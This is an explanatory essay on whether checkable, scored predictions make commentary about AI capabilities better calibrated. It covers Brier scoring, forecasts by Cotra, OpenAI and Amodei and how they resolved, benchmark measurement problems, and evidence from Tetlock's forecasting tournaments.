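# Checkable predictions and public corrections in AI capability commentary: do they give better-calibrated information?

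## What it means for a commentator to be well calibrated

A commentator is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the things they describe happen. For example, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability come true. Weather forecasters have measured this for decades, and some people now apply the same measure to public talk about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that talk consists of capability claims, which are statements by executives, researchers, journalists and critics about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. Some of these commentators word their claims so that opponents would agree on whether they came true, record the results, and publicly admit when they were wrong, while others do none of this. It is harder than it seems to establish whether these practices give readers better-calibrated information.

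OpenAI's policy statement *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) includes this forecast for 2026: "we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries". Ten weeks later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests how well AI systems do long software tasks, published a list of forecasts for the same year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was that by 31 December 2026 AI would solve the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. AI systems had won gold in 2025 but had all failed the last problem. Cotra gave this forecast and four others a probability of about 80% each, and expected to get four of the five right.

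Cotra's prediction is checkable because it has an outcome, a date and a reasonably clear test. In July, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI system to earn a perfect score at the Olympiad, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A perfect score includes the hardest problem, whichever one that was. One minor question is whether the attempt cost too much to count, because Cotra had in mind a computing budget comparable to a human's pay for the same task but gave no figure. Apart from that, a reader can record that she gave the prediction an 80% chance and it came true.

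OpenAI's prediction of "very small" discoveries by AI in 2026 has no clear outcome to score. OpenAI didn't define "very small" or specify whether a result counts if a mathematician chose the question and the machine found the proof. A reader who thinks AI did far more than this in 2026 could mark the prediction right, since a system that makes large discoveries can presumably make small ones, or wrong, since OpenAI placed "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. Almost no outcome in 2026 would have forced the company to admit it was wrong. It also gave no probability, so even if readers agreed on the outcome, they couldn't tell how much it should surprise the company.

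### Scoring a set of claims

Forecasters call the act of deciding whether a claim came true its resolution. Once a speaker has a number of resolved claims, a single figure can sum them up. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that most concerns us here while working at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the form for yes-or-no events, which in slightly different letters is

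$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the speaker gave to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1. (Brier's own formula adds the gap for "yes" to the gap for "no", so his figures are twice as large.)

Suppose a speaker gives each of ten claims an 80% chance, and eight come true. The forecasts are off by 0.2 on the eight hits and by 0.8 on the two misses, so the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, and their average over the ten claims is 0.16. If the speaker had said 95% each time, the squared errors would be 0.0025 on the hits and 0.9025 on the misses, for an average of 0.1825. The extra confidence reduces the error slightly on each hit but increases it much more on each miss. Someone who says 50% every time has an average squared error of 0.25 whatever happens.

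The speaker who said 80% is perfectly calibrated, and yet has given no hint as to which two of the ten claims would fail. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. *Calibration in Context* (2026) shows how the two qualities enter the score:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score of a speaker who gives every claim a probability equal to the base rate, the share of claims that came true. The table applies this to the ten claims and adds a speaker who can tell some of them apart.

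| Probabilities given to the ten claims | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 95% to all ten | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| 50% to all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 100% to five (all come true), 60% to five (three come true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The top and bottom rows are equally well calibrated, but only the speaker in the bottom row helps anyone choose between claims. Brier made the same point with a table of ten actual forecasts, in which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The real forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored a better 0.19. Brier wrote that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, provided the forecaster has the skill to make them.

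*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should at least have a score lower than its uncertainty term. The calibrated speaker who always says 80% just misses this standard, because their score equals the uncertainty term.

The uncertainty term is also why scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that this term reflects the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. A commentator who chooses the questions also chooses how difficult they are. Someone who makes fifty very safe claims about AI, gives each a 98% probability and sees 49 come true will score about 0.02. That is six times better than the best speaker's score in the table, even though the claims may have told readers nothing new.

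### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier had a practical worry. Under a bad scoring system forecasters find it easier to study the system than the weather, and they start "hedging" or "playing the system". His score removes the reason to do so. Suppose a commentator privately believes that a claim has probability $q$ and publishes $p$. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

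She can't change the second term on the right. The first is zero if she publishes what she believes, and it grows with the square of any exaggeration or hedge. If she believes 80% but publishes 95%, this gives her an expected penalty of 0.0225, as shown in the second row of the table. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, only reporting her actual belief gives a forecaster the best expected score.

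Cruder scoring rules lack this property. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that when a grader counts only hits and misses, all that matters is which side of 50% a probability falls on, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Averaging the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. A commentator who believes 80% would expect a gap of 0.32 if she said 80% and 0.20 if she said 100%.

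Counts of correct predictions are nonetheless common in AI commentary. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, graded his own "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and judged sixteen of the seventeen correct. He was almost perfectly calibrated if "high confidence" meant 95% but too cautious if it meant 75%, and the count alone doesn't show which he meant.

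A proper scoring rule also gives no incentive for honesty to people who do not care about their score. A commentator who earns a living from attention may benefit more from claiming 95% confidence than from admitting to 80%, and no scoring rule changes that unless the audience looks at the record.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. OpenAI's prediction of small discoveries comes close to failing that test. The test is awkward to apply to probabilities, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If every AI system had failed the hardest Olympiad problem, that would not have refuted Cotra's 80% forecast, since she had allowed a one in five chance of failure.

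Testing a probability therefore takes a series of claims, and a longer one than most people would guess. Even if a speaker's 95% claims really do come true 95% of the time, there is about a 9% chance that two or more in a set of ten will fail, so the overconfident speaker in the table might just have been unlucky. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for 80 hits in a hundred, because the chance of a result that poor is below one in a million. These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims about AI mostly are not, because many of them depend on the same general pace of progress. When Cotra reviewed her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems). A dozen errors of that kind may all come from a single misjudgment of how fast AI would progress that year.

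When a claim rests on one exam, luck in which problems were set adds to the noise. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that that summer's gold medals were poor evidence about progress, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far beyond any system.

### The people with no score

It is hard to find out whether commentators who make checkable claims are better calibrated than those who don't, mainly because the second group has no Brier scores to compare. Some commentators in that group may still have excellent private judgment.

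Forecasts too vague to check are easy to find. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* takes its title from a forecast by Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, and it is hard to think of a result that would make that forecast false. Marcus predicted, alongside some much firmer claims, that work on new approaches to AI "will escalate". Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, introduced their own list of concrete forecasts by complaining that the refrain "AI is going to change everything" is not very useful. Cotra has made clear predictions, but not always. She suspected that in earlier years she had underrated progress on benchmarks and overrated AI's practical usefulness, but she had registered no clear predictions then, "so it's hard to say".

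A few outsiders have tried to score AI commentators' predictions for them. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed twelve forecasts, of which five had been resolved and one was correct. The site collects the loudest public predictions, so this one-in-five hit rate doesn't describe AI commentators in general. inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a similar but less substantial effort, lists claims that are too vague to evaluate but doesn't score them. That is a sensible rule, but it means that if nine of a commentator's ten claims are vague, their record is based only on the remaining one.

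Graders also have to supply a probability when the speaker didn't give one. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The Ledger lists this as a miss. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, called it mostly false and added that the uneven abilities of AI systems made it difficult to judge. The two verdicts are similar, but a Brier score requires a number, and Musk said only "probably". The score therefore depends partly on the number the grader picks. The penalty for the miss is 0.30 if Musk meant 55% and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

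The claims that matter most to many readers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody has a resolved forecast of AGI's arrival, and that past predictions were mostly informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. They also warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that a commentator's forecasts for 2035 are well calibrated.

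### How keeping score could go with accuracy

If someone filled in the missing side and found that commentators who keep score are more accurate, there would still be several possible explanations, with different consequences.

Careful people may be more likely to keep score in the first place. If so, the habit identifies careful commentators without making them more careful, and pressing everyone else to adopt it would achieve little. This selection effect need not favour score-keepers, either. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI, and remarked that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive things soon. People who volunteer predictions may therefore be bolder than average as well as more careful.

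Another is discipline, because having to write a checkable claim might make a person think harder before speaking. No direct evidence of this exists for AI commentators, but something like it happened when Cotra set out her tasks for 2026. She noticed that a precise forecast would have to say how much computing the AI may use, and she had to consider whether that would change her answers. Someone who says only that AI will soon be good at maths doesn't have to consider this. But having to write checkable claims may also draw people towards whatever is easy to measure.

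The remaining route is for the speaker to learn from the results. In a series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their probability scale was off, and Brier concluded that they should adjust it. Without the record, they would have had no reason to. AI commentators get their feedback more slowly, and the capabilities they forecast keep changing. Cotra found that she had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025. Only a few weeks into 2026, she decided that her new forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She learned of her error quickly, but it is much less certain that one year's errors show which way to adjust the next year's forecasts.

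A track record (the full list of a speaker's resolved claims, misses included) could help readers even if none of this makes any speaker more accurate, because it shows them how far to discount what they hear. If a commentator's 95% claims come true 80% of the time, readers who know this can treat 95% as 80%. In the worked example, that lowers the score from 0.1825 to 0.16 without any effort from the commentator. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers a rule of this kind for the heads of AI companies. Over the previous 18 months, what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He worked out the rule after the fact, and it will help only while their optimism stays about the same.

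Readers can use a speaker's record to adjust for consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, but this doesn't help if the speaker can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a speaker answers 50% to every question, for example, no adjustment will show which events are more likely. Records are therefore most useful to the audience of a speaker who knows a lot but habitually exaggerates, which describes some executives fairly well.

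### A study that would settle it

Nobody has randomly assigned AI commentators to keep score of their predictions. A study that did so would need to recruit several hundred commentators, including people who have never published a numerical prediction, and first ask each of them whether they want a public record. Everyone would then privately give probabilities on the same set of AI questions every few months for some years. Researchers would also randomly assign them to three groups. The first would do nothing more, the second would publish checkable claims but never see a score, and the third would publish checkable claims, receive their scores and correct their misses in public.

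The private answers would let the researchers separate the explanations. Among people who only give private answers, selection would appear as a gap between those who had wanted a record and those who had not. If writing checkable claims makes people think harder, the unscored publishers should do better than this group from the first round. If people learn from feedback, those who see their scores should outperform the unscored publishers by a growing margin over the rounds. Separately, showing the records to a random half of readers would test whether the readers' own probabilities improve.

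The study would be expensive and imperfect. Giving private probabilities is already a mild form of the practice, so the comparison group would be partly treated and the study would probably underestimate the effect. Separating the 80% speaker in the table from the 95% speaker by two standard errors would take about 115 independent questions, with both answering the same ones, and AI questions that resolve within a year or two overlap heavily. Recruitment would also be difficult, because an executive whose company is raising money has little reason to share a private estimate that differs from the public one, and the missing scores of such executives matter most. For now, the closest substitutes are forecasting tournaments, most of them about geopolitics, and the records that some AI forecasters have chosen to leave.

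## Turning a claim about AI into one that can be checked

How much readers can learn from a record of predictions depends on how the speaker worded them. A checkable claim needs an outcome, a date, a probability, and a data source and judge named in advance. Speakers most often leave out the source and the judge.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. His forecast had a number and a deadline, which made it more definite than most forecasts about AI, but people were still arguing a year later about whether it had come true.

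### What the wording has to settle

The definition of the outcome has to cover awkward cases as well as easy ones. For example, it should make clear whether a script that AI writes and an engineer runs once and deletes counts as code. One way to find such gaps is to imagine that the result falls just short of the prediction, and ask how the speaker might argue that it came true anyway. If there is a decent argument, the wording needs more work.

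Dates are easier to specify, although "within six months" can mean that something happens once before the deadline or that it is still true on the day. Suitable data is harder to find for AI than for most subjects. Weather stations publish rainfall, but only Anthropic can count its own code, and it doesn't have to publish the result. A careful forecaster writes down which figure will be used to judge the prediction and what happens if nobody releases it.

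A claim needs a judge because no wording covers every case. Someone has to decide the unclear cases after the result is known, when it is obvious whom each decision would favour. Self-grading leaves those decisions to the speaker, who has the most to gain. An outside judge can also get it wrong, but if the speaker names the judge beforehand, neither side can choose a more favourable one later.

### What readers hear in "likely"

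Speakers often use words where they should give a probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the CIA office responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

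Later researchers found a similar spread among ordinary readers. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, and readings of "real possibility" again ranged from roughly 20% to 80%. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in 1986 that people also read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event. If this holds for AI, a reader who already expects fast progress will read an executive's "likely" as a higher probability than a sceptic will.

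Defining probability terms in a glossary does little to help readers interpret them correctly. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that people reading the panel's sentences took such terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even with the definitions in front of them. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the number beside the word, and Budescu and colleagues later found the same across 24 countries.

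AI companies rarely state the probability behind a forecast. Anthropic has written that "we expect" powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers what probability this means but concludes only that some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%.

### Ninety per cent of the code

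On 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs, Amodei said that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that he thought "we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He gave no probability for either statement. Minutes earlier, he had put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for a much broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

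Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast about "all the code produced", and its photo caption used "will" where he had said "may".

If he meant all code everywhere, he was wrong by a wide margin. After the six months, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better measurements are consistent with it. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

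A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Amodei introduced it with the words "what we are finding", which might refer to the company's own experience. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopted this reading about seven months after the forecast, and had to decide several things that Amodei hadn't. It counted the kind of code that employees write or might have written, if they merged it into a shared code base. It left out data that AI systems generate for training, and probably one-off scripts. By that measure, it put AI's share at roughly 50%, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

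| What "the code" means | AI's share around the deadline | Did the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | 20–40% (Claude's estimates, in The Information) | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood Research) | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% (Redwood Research) | Unclear |
| Code on some teams at Anthropic | About 90% (Redwood Research) | Yes |

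Amodei's accounts of the result varied. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which the forecast could be right or clearly wrong. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams you know not uniformly". As Redwood Research noted, journalists used his first answer. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that it had "happened, at least at some places". None of these statements is a public correction, because Amodei did not say plainly that the forecast was wrong and how.

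The company's figures varied as well. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, finally gave a figure with a method, reporting that in May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure was conservative, partly because the company's system for tracing who wrote what has gaps.

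Amodei's forecast is best judged as right about the direction but too early. He spoke shortly after Anthropic released its coding agent, before which Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Seven months later it wrote about half. Amodei's forecast of 90% was therefore off by about 40 percentage points, while a sceptic who expected the share to stay around 5% would have been off by about 45. Redwood Research guessed that the company would reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast, which fits Todd's rule that things AI executives expect within six months take six to 18 months.

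The forecast's score depends on what Amodei meant and on what probability we assign, since he gave none. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. At 65%, Amodei's Brier score for this one claim is 0.42 if he meant merged code at Anthropic and 0.12 if he meant some of its teams.

One more sentence in March 2025 could have prevented most of this. For example, Amodei could have said there was a 65% chance that AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's code base in the month to 10 September, by a count that the company would publish and a named outsider would check. That forecast would have been less quotable, and the count would have come in below 90%.

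### The automated research intern

OpenAI set a clear date for its best-known target but didn't clearly define the outcome. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post on X about the plans, he said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and that OpenAI might fail completely. The Information called the target a "very specific prediction". The month was specific, but "intern-level" is vague because human interns range from people who format spreadsheets to people who write good papers.

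OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly explained what "intern" meant about six months before the deadline. In March 2026 he told an interviewer that the intern would take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", The Decoder reported. That spring, a podcast host asked him how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone. He answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He expected to give the intern a particular technical idea to try out, but not to tell it to improve the models and leave it to work out how.

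On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to what Pachocki had said in March, but easier to meet in one respect, because "including" allows most of the tasks to be much shorter. The definition doesn't mention the hundreds of thousands of processors, or how often the system has to succeed.

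The most widely reported evidence was that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of running time. A single agent left running for 24 hours therefore counts as three agent-workdays, whether or not it achieves anything. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned readers about this misreading.

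Other figures were closer to the question. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The written account gives no such figure for tasks lasting several days, which the definition depends on. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a lot.

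Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade itself. Outsiders could not rerun the analysis because the tasks and their records are private.

There is still a good case that the target was met. Interns do need directions and regular help, so the interventions don't count against the claim, and Pachocki had described the few-day standard well before the deadline. Outside evidence on a rival's system also makes the result believable. Anthropic reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, could handle software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, or two working days, with a success rate of about 50%. Anthropic estimates that this measure has recently doubled roughly every four months, so systems that sometimes finish few-day tasks by September would roughly fit the trend. However,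 software tasks are easier to specify than research, and METR didn't test the intern.

OpenAI probably met its target by Pachocki's March definition, but that is weak evidence of how well calibrated the company is. "Plausible" could mean 30% or 80%, and it is hard to describe an outcome in September 2026 that would have required OpenAI to announce a miss. Under a stricter version, an outsider might have drawn fifty tasks of a few days each from the company's research logs, and agents would have had to finish half of them with at most one intervention per task.

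Amodei's forecast was easier to check, and he got worse press for it. Redwood Research worried about this effect when it judged his forecast wrong, and promised to go out of its way to praise executives who make specific short-term predictions. If critics only punish people who give numbers, executives will learn to use vague words like "plausible" instead.

### Why benchmarks are easy to score

Benchmarks avoid many of these problems. The tasks are fixed, outsiders can often run them, and the result is a number with a date. One forecaster predicted that AI would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The high score was 37.2%, so jessicata could mark the prediction false in one line.

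The number can still change for reasons unrelated to ability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a score depends on besides the AI system: the benchmark version, the instructions, the computing budget and the grading method. His clearest example is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that an AI system completes half the time. METR revised this test, and Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a fourfold improvement on the old version would become more than fivefold on the new. Seven systems is a small sample, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Even so, a forecast that AI will reach a given time horizon by a given date could come true on one version and fail on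 the other, so it needs to name the version.

METR's test also supplied 52 of the 71 numerical findings in Costa's collection. He chose his sources by hand, so the share is only a rough guide to the wider field. But if many forecasts depend on a single testing programme, one flaw in its tasks could make them all wrong.

Sarma and colleagues also report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the results to distinguish between them. They add that test questions often leak into the data developers use to train their systems. According to Anthropic, scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. On some benchmarks, the highest achievable score is below 100% because the questions or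 the official answers contain mistakes. A forecast of 99% on one of these could fail even if the AI system made no errors.

An AI system can also score high on a test and still lack part of what people want from the ability. SWE-bench gives a system a real bug report and counts the fix as correct if the code passes the project's tests. Anthropic says good code must also be clear enough for another engineer to build on. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code, and tests that check only whether code works would not have shown this.

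### Whether the checkable questions are the less important ones

A common objection to scoring forecasts is that it draws attention to trivial questions. People want to know whether AI will take their jobs or start to improve itself, but forecasters predict test scores and line counts. Amodei's forecast partly supports this objection. Patel pointed out to him that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense. Amodei agreed that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". He said it was far from AI doing 90% of everything a software engineer does, and further still from a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

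Even an agreed line count leaves the more important question open. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the real gain with a standard economic model. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, and their code output rises by a factor $M$ while the rest of their work stays the same, then their total output rises by

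$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers spend half their time on coding and produce eight times the code, this comes to $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the research. Kwa then considered reasons the new code might be worth less than the old. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and speeds up routine code more than critical code, the gain drops to around 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. His best guess was about 2.5, and he noted that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code. The two guesses cover different times and slightly different groups of people, but they suggest that a line count leaves a lot of room for disagreement about productivity.

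Asking staff how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with AI, but the company believed the true figure was somewhat lower. An earlier METR experiment showed how wrong such impressions can be. In early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks a group of open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

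That trial answered a more important question than any line count, so important claims can be checked if someone funds a good measurement. Such measurements take time, though, and may not remain possible. By 2026, according to Kwa, programmers so strongly preferred working with AI that METR could no longer run a randomised trial of this kind. Demand for engineers is easier to track, since governments and job sites already count jobs and vacancies, but employers may take years to respond to a new capability. The objection is therefore mostly right about the questions that are easiest to check, and much less so about important questions in general.

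Claims about AI are harder to check when companies hold all the data. Redwood Research expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was wrong, but warned that outsiders might have to wait longer to find out if companies didn't release their strongest systems. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This threshold is important, but like "90 percent of the code", it lacks an agreed measure. OpenAI has made a start by sorting its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to reporting the results. It measured each phase by the amount of text the agents produced, and found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of their work. But a decision about what to study may take only one sentence, so the amount of text is a poor guide to how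 much of the planning AI has taken over.

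## What scoring does to forecasters: evidence from tournaments

Speakers may forecast differently when they know their claims are worded clearly enough to be scored. Most of the evidence comes from politics, where psychologists have scored forecasters since the 1980s. They have randomly assigned people to training, to teams and to different kinds of grading, but hardly ever to being scored or left unscored, which is the comparison that matters most for AI commentators.

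### Experts without a scoreboard

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, and Tetlock asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* counts 82,361 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, according to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*. A rating of 7 therefore meant a probability of 70%.

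The experts did about as well as dilettantes (well-informed professionals who answered questions outside their own field), according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful" in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. But Tetlock found no area where experts clearly beat crude rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue. One reason is that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and experts did this more than dilettantes.

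The experts were also overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields, and only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their fields.

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but thinking style did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas, and found that foxes were more accurate. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of one of Tetlock's talks, hedgehogs sometimes got a dramatic prediction right but also made many wrong ones, such as a global depression or the Dow Jones index at 36,000.

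Experts who were more popular with the media tended to be more overconfident. This could be because producers choose confident guests or because guests learn to sound confident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants a lot of media attention.

Tetlock ended his Long Now talk with the advice to "keep brutally honest score". His study, in which only the researcher kept score, couldn't test that advice, because the experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probabilities and no prompt feedback on their results, as Moore and colleagues point out.

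### What training and teamwork did

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university teams. Tetlock helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project. After two years his team was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four.

The project recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, science blogs and word of mouth. They gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could change their answers until each question closed, usually after about three months. They received $150 or $250 a year, regardless of accuracy. Each volunteer could see their own Brier score, and a leaderboard showed the best forecasters in each group.

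*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments. The researchers randomly chose some people to take a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Separately, they randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

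The Brier scores in the table are from Mellers and colleagues, for forecasts made around the middle of the second year's questions. They are on Brier's doubled scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The other columns are from Moore and colleagues and cover three years. "Confidence" in those columns is the probability that people gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

| Group | Brier score | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
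|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 0.36 | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 0.32 | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 0.28 | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made people less sure of themselves, while teamwork mostly made them right more often. Because people were randomly assigned to these conditions, selection can't explain the differences. The benefit of a single short training course lasted until the end of a season of eight to ten months, and over the four years training improved the scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%.

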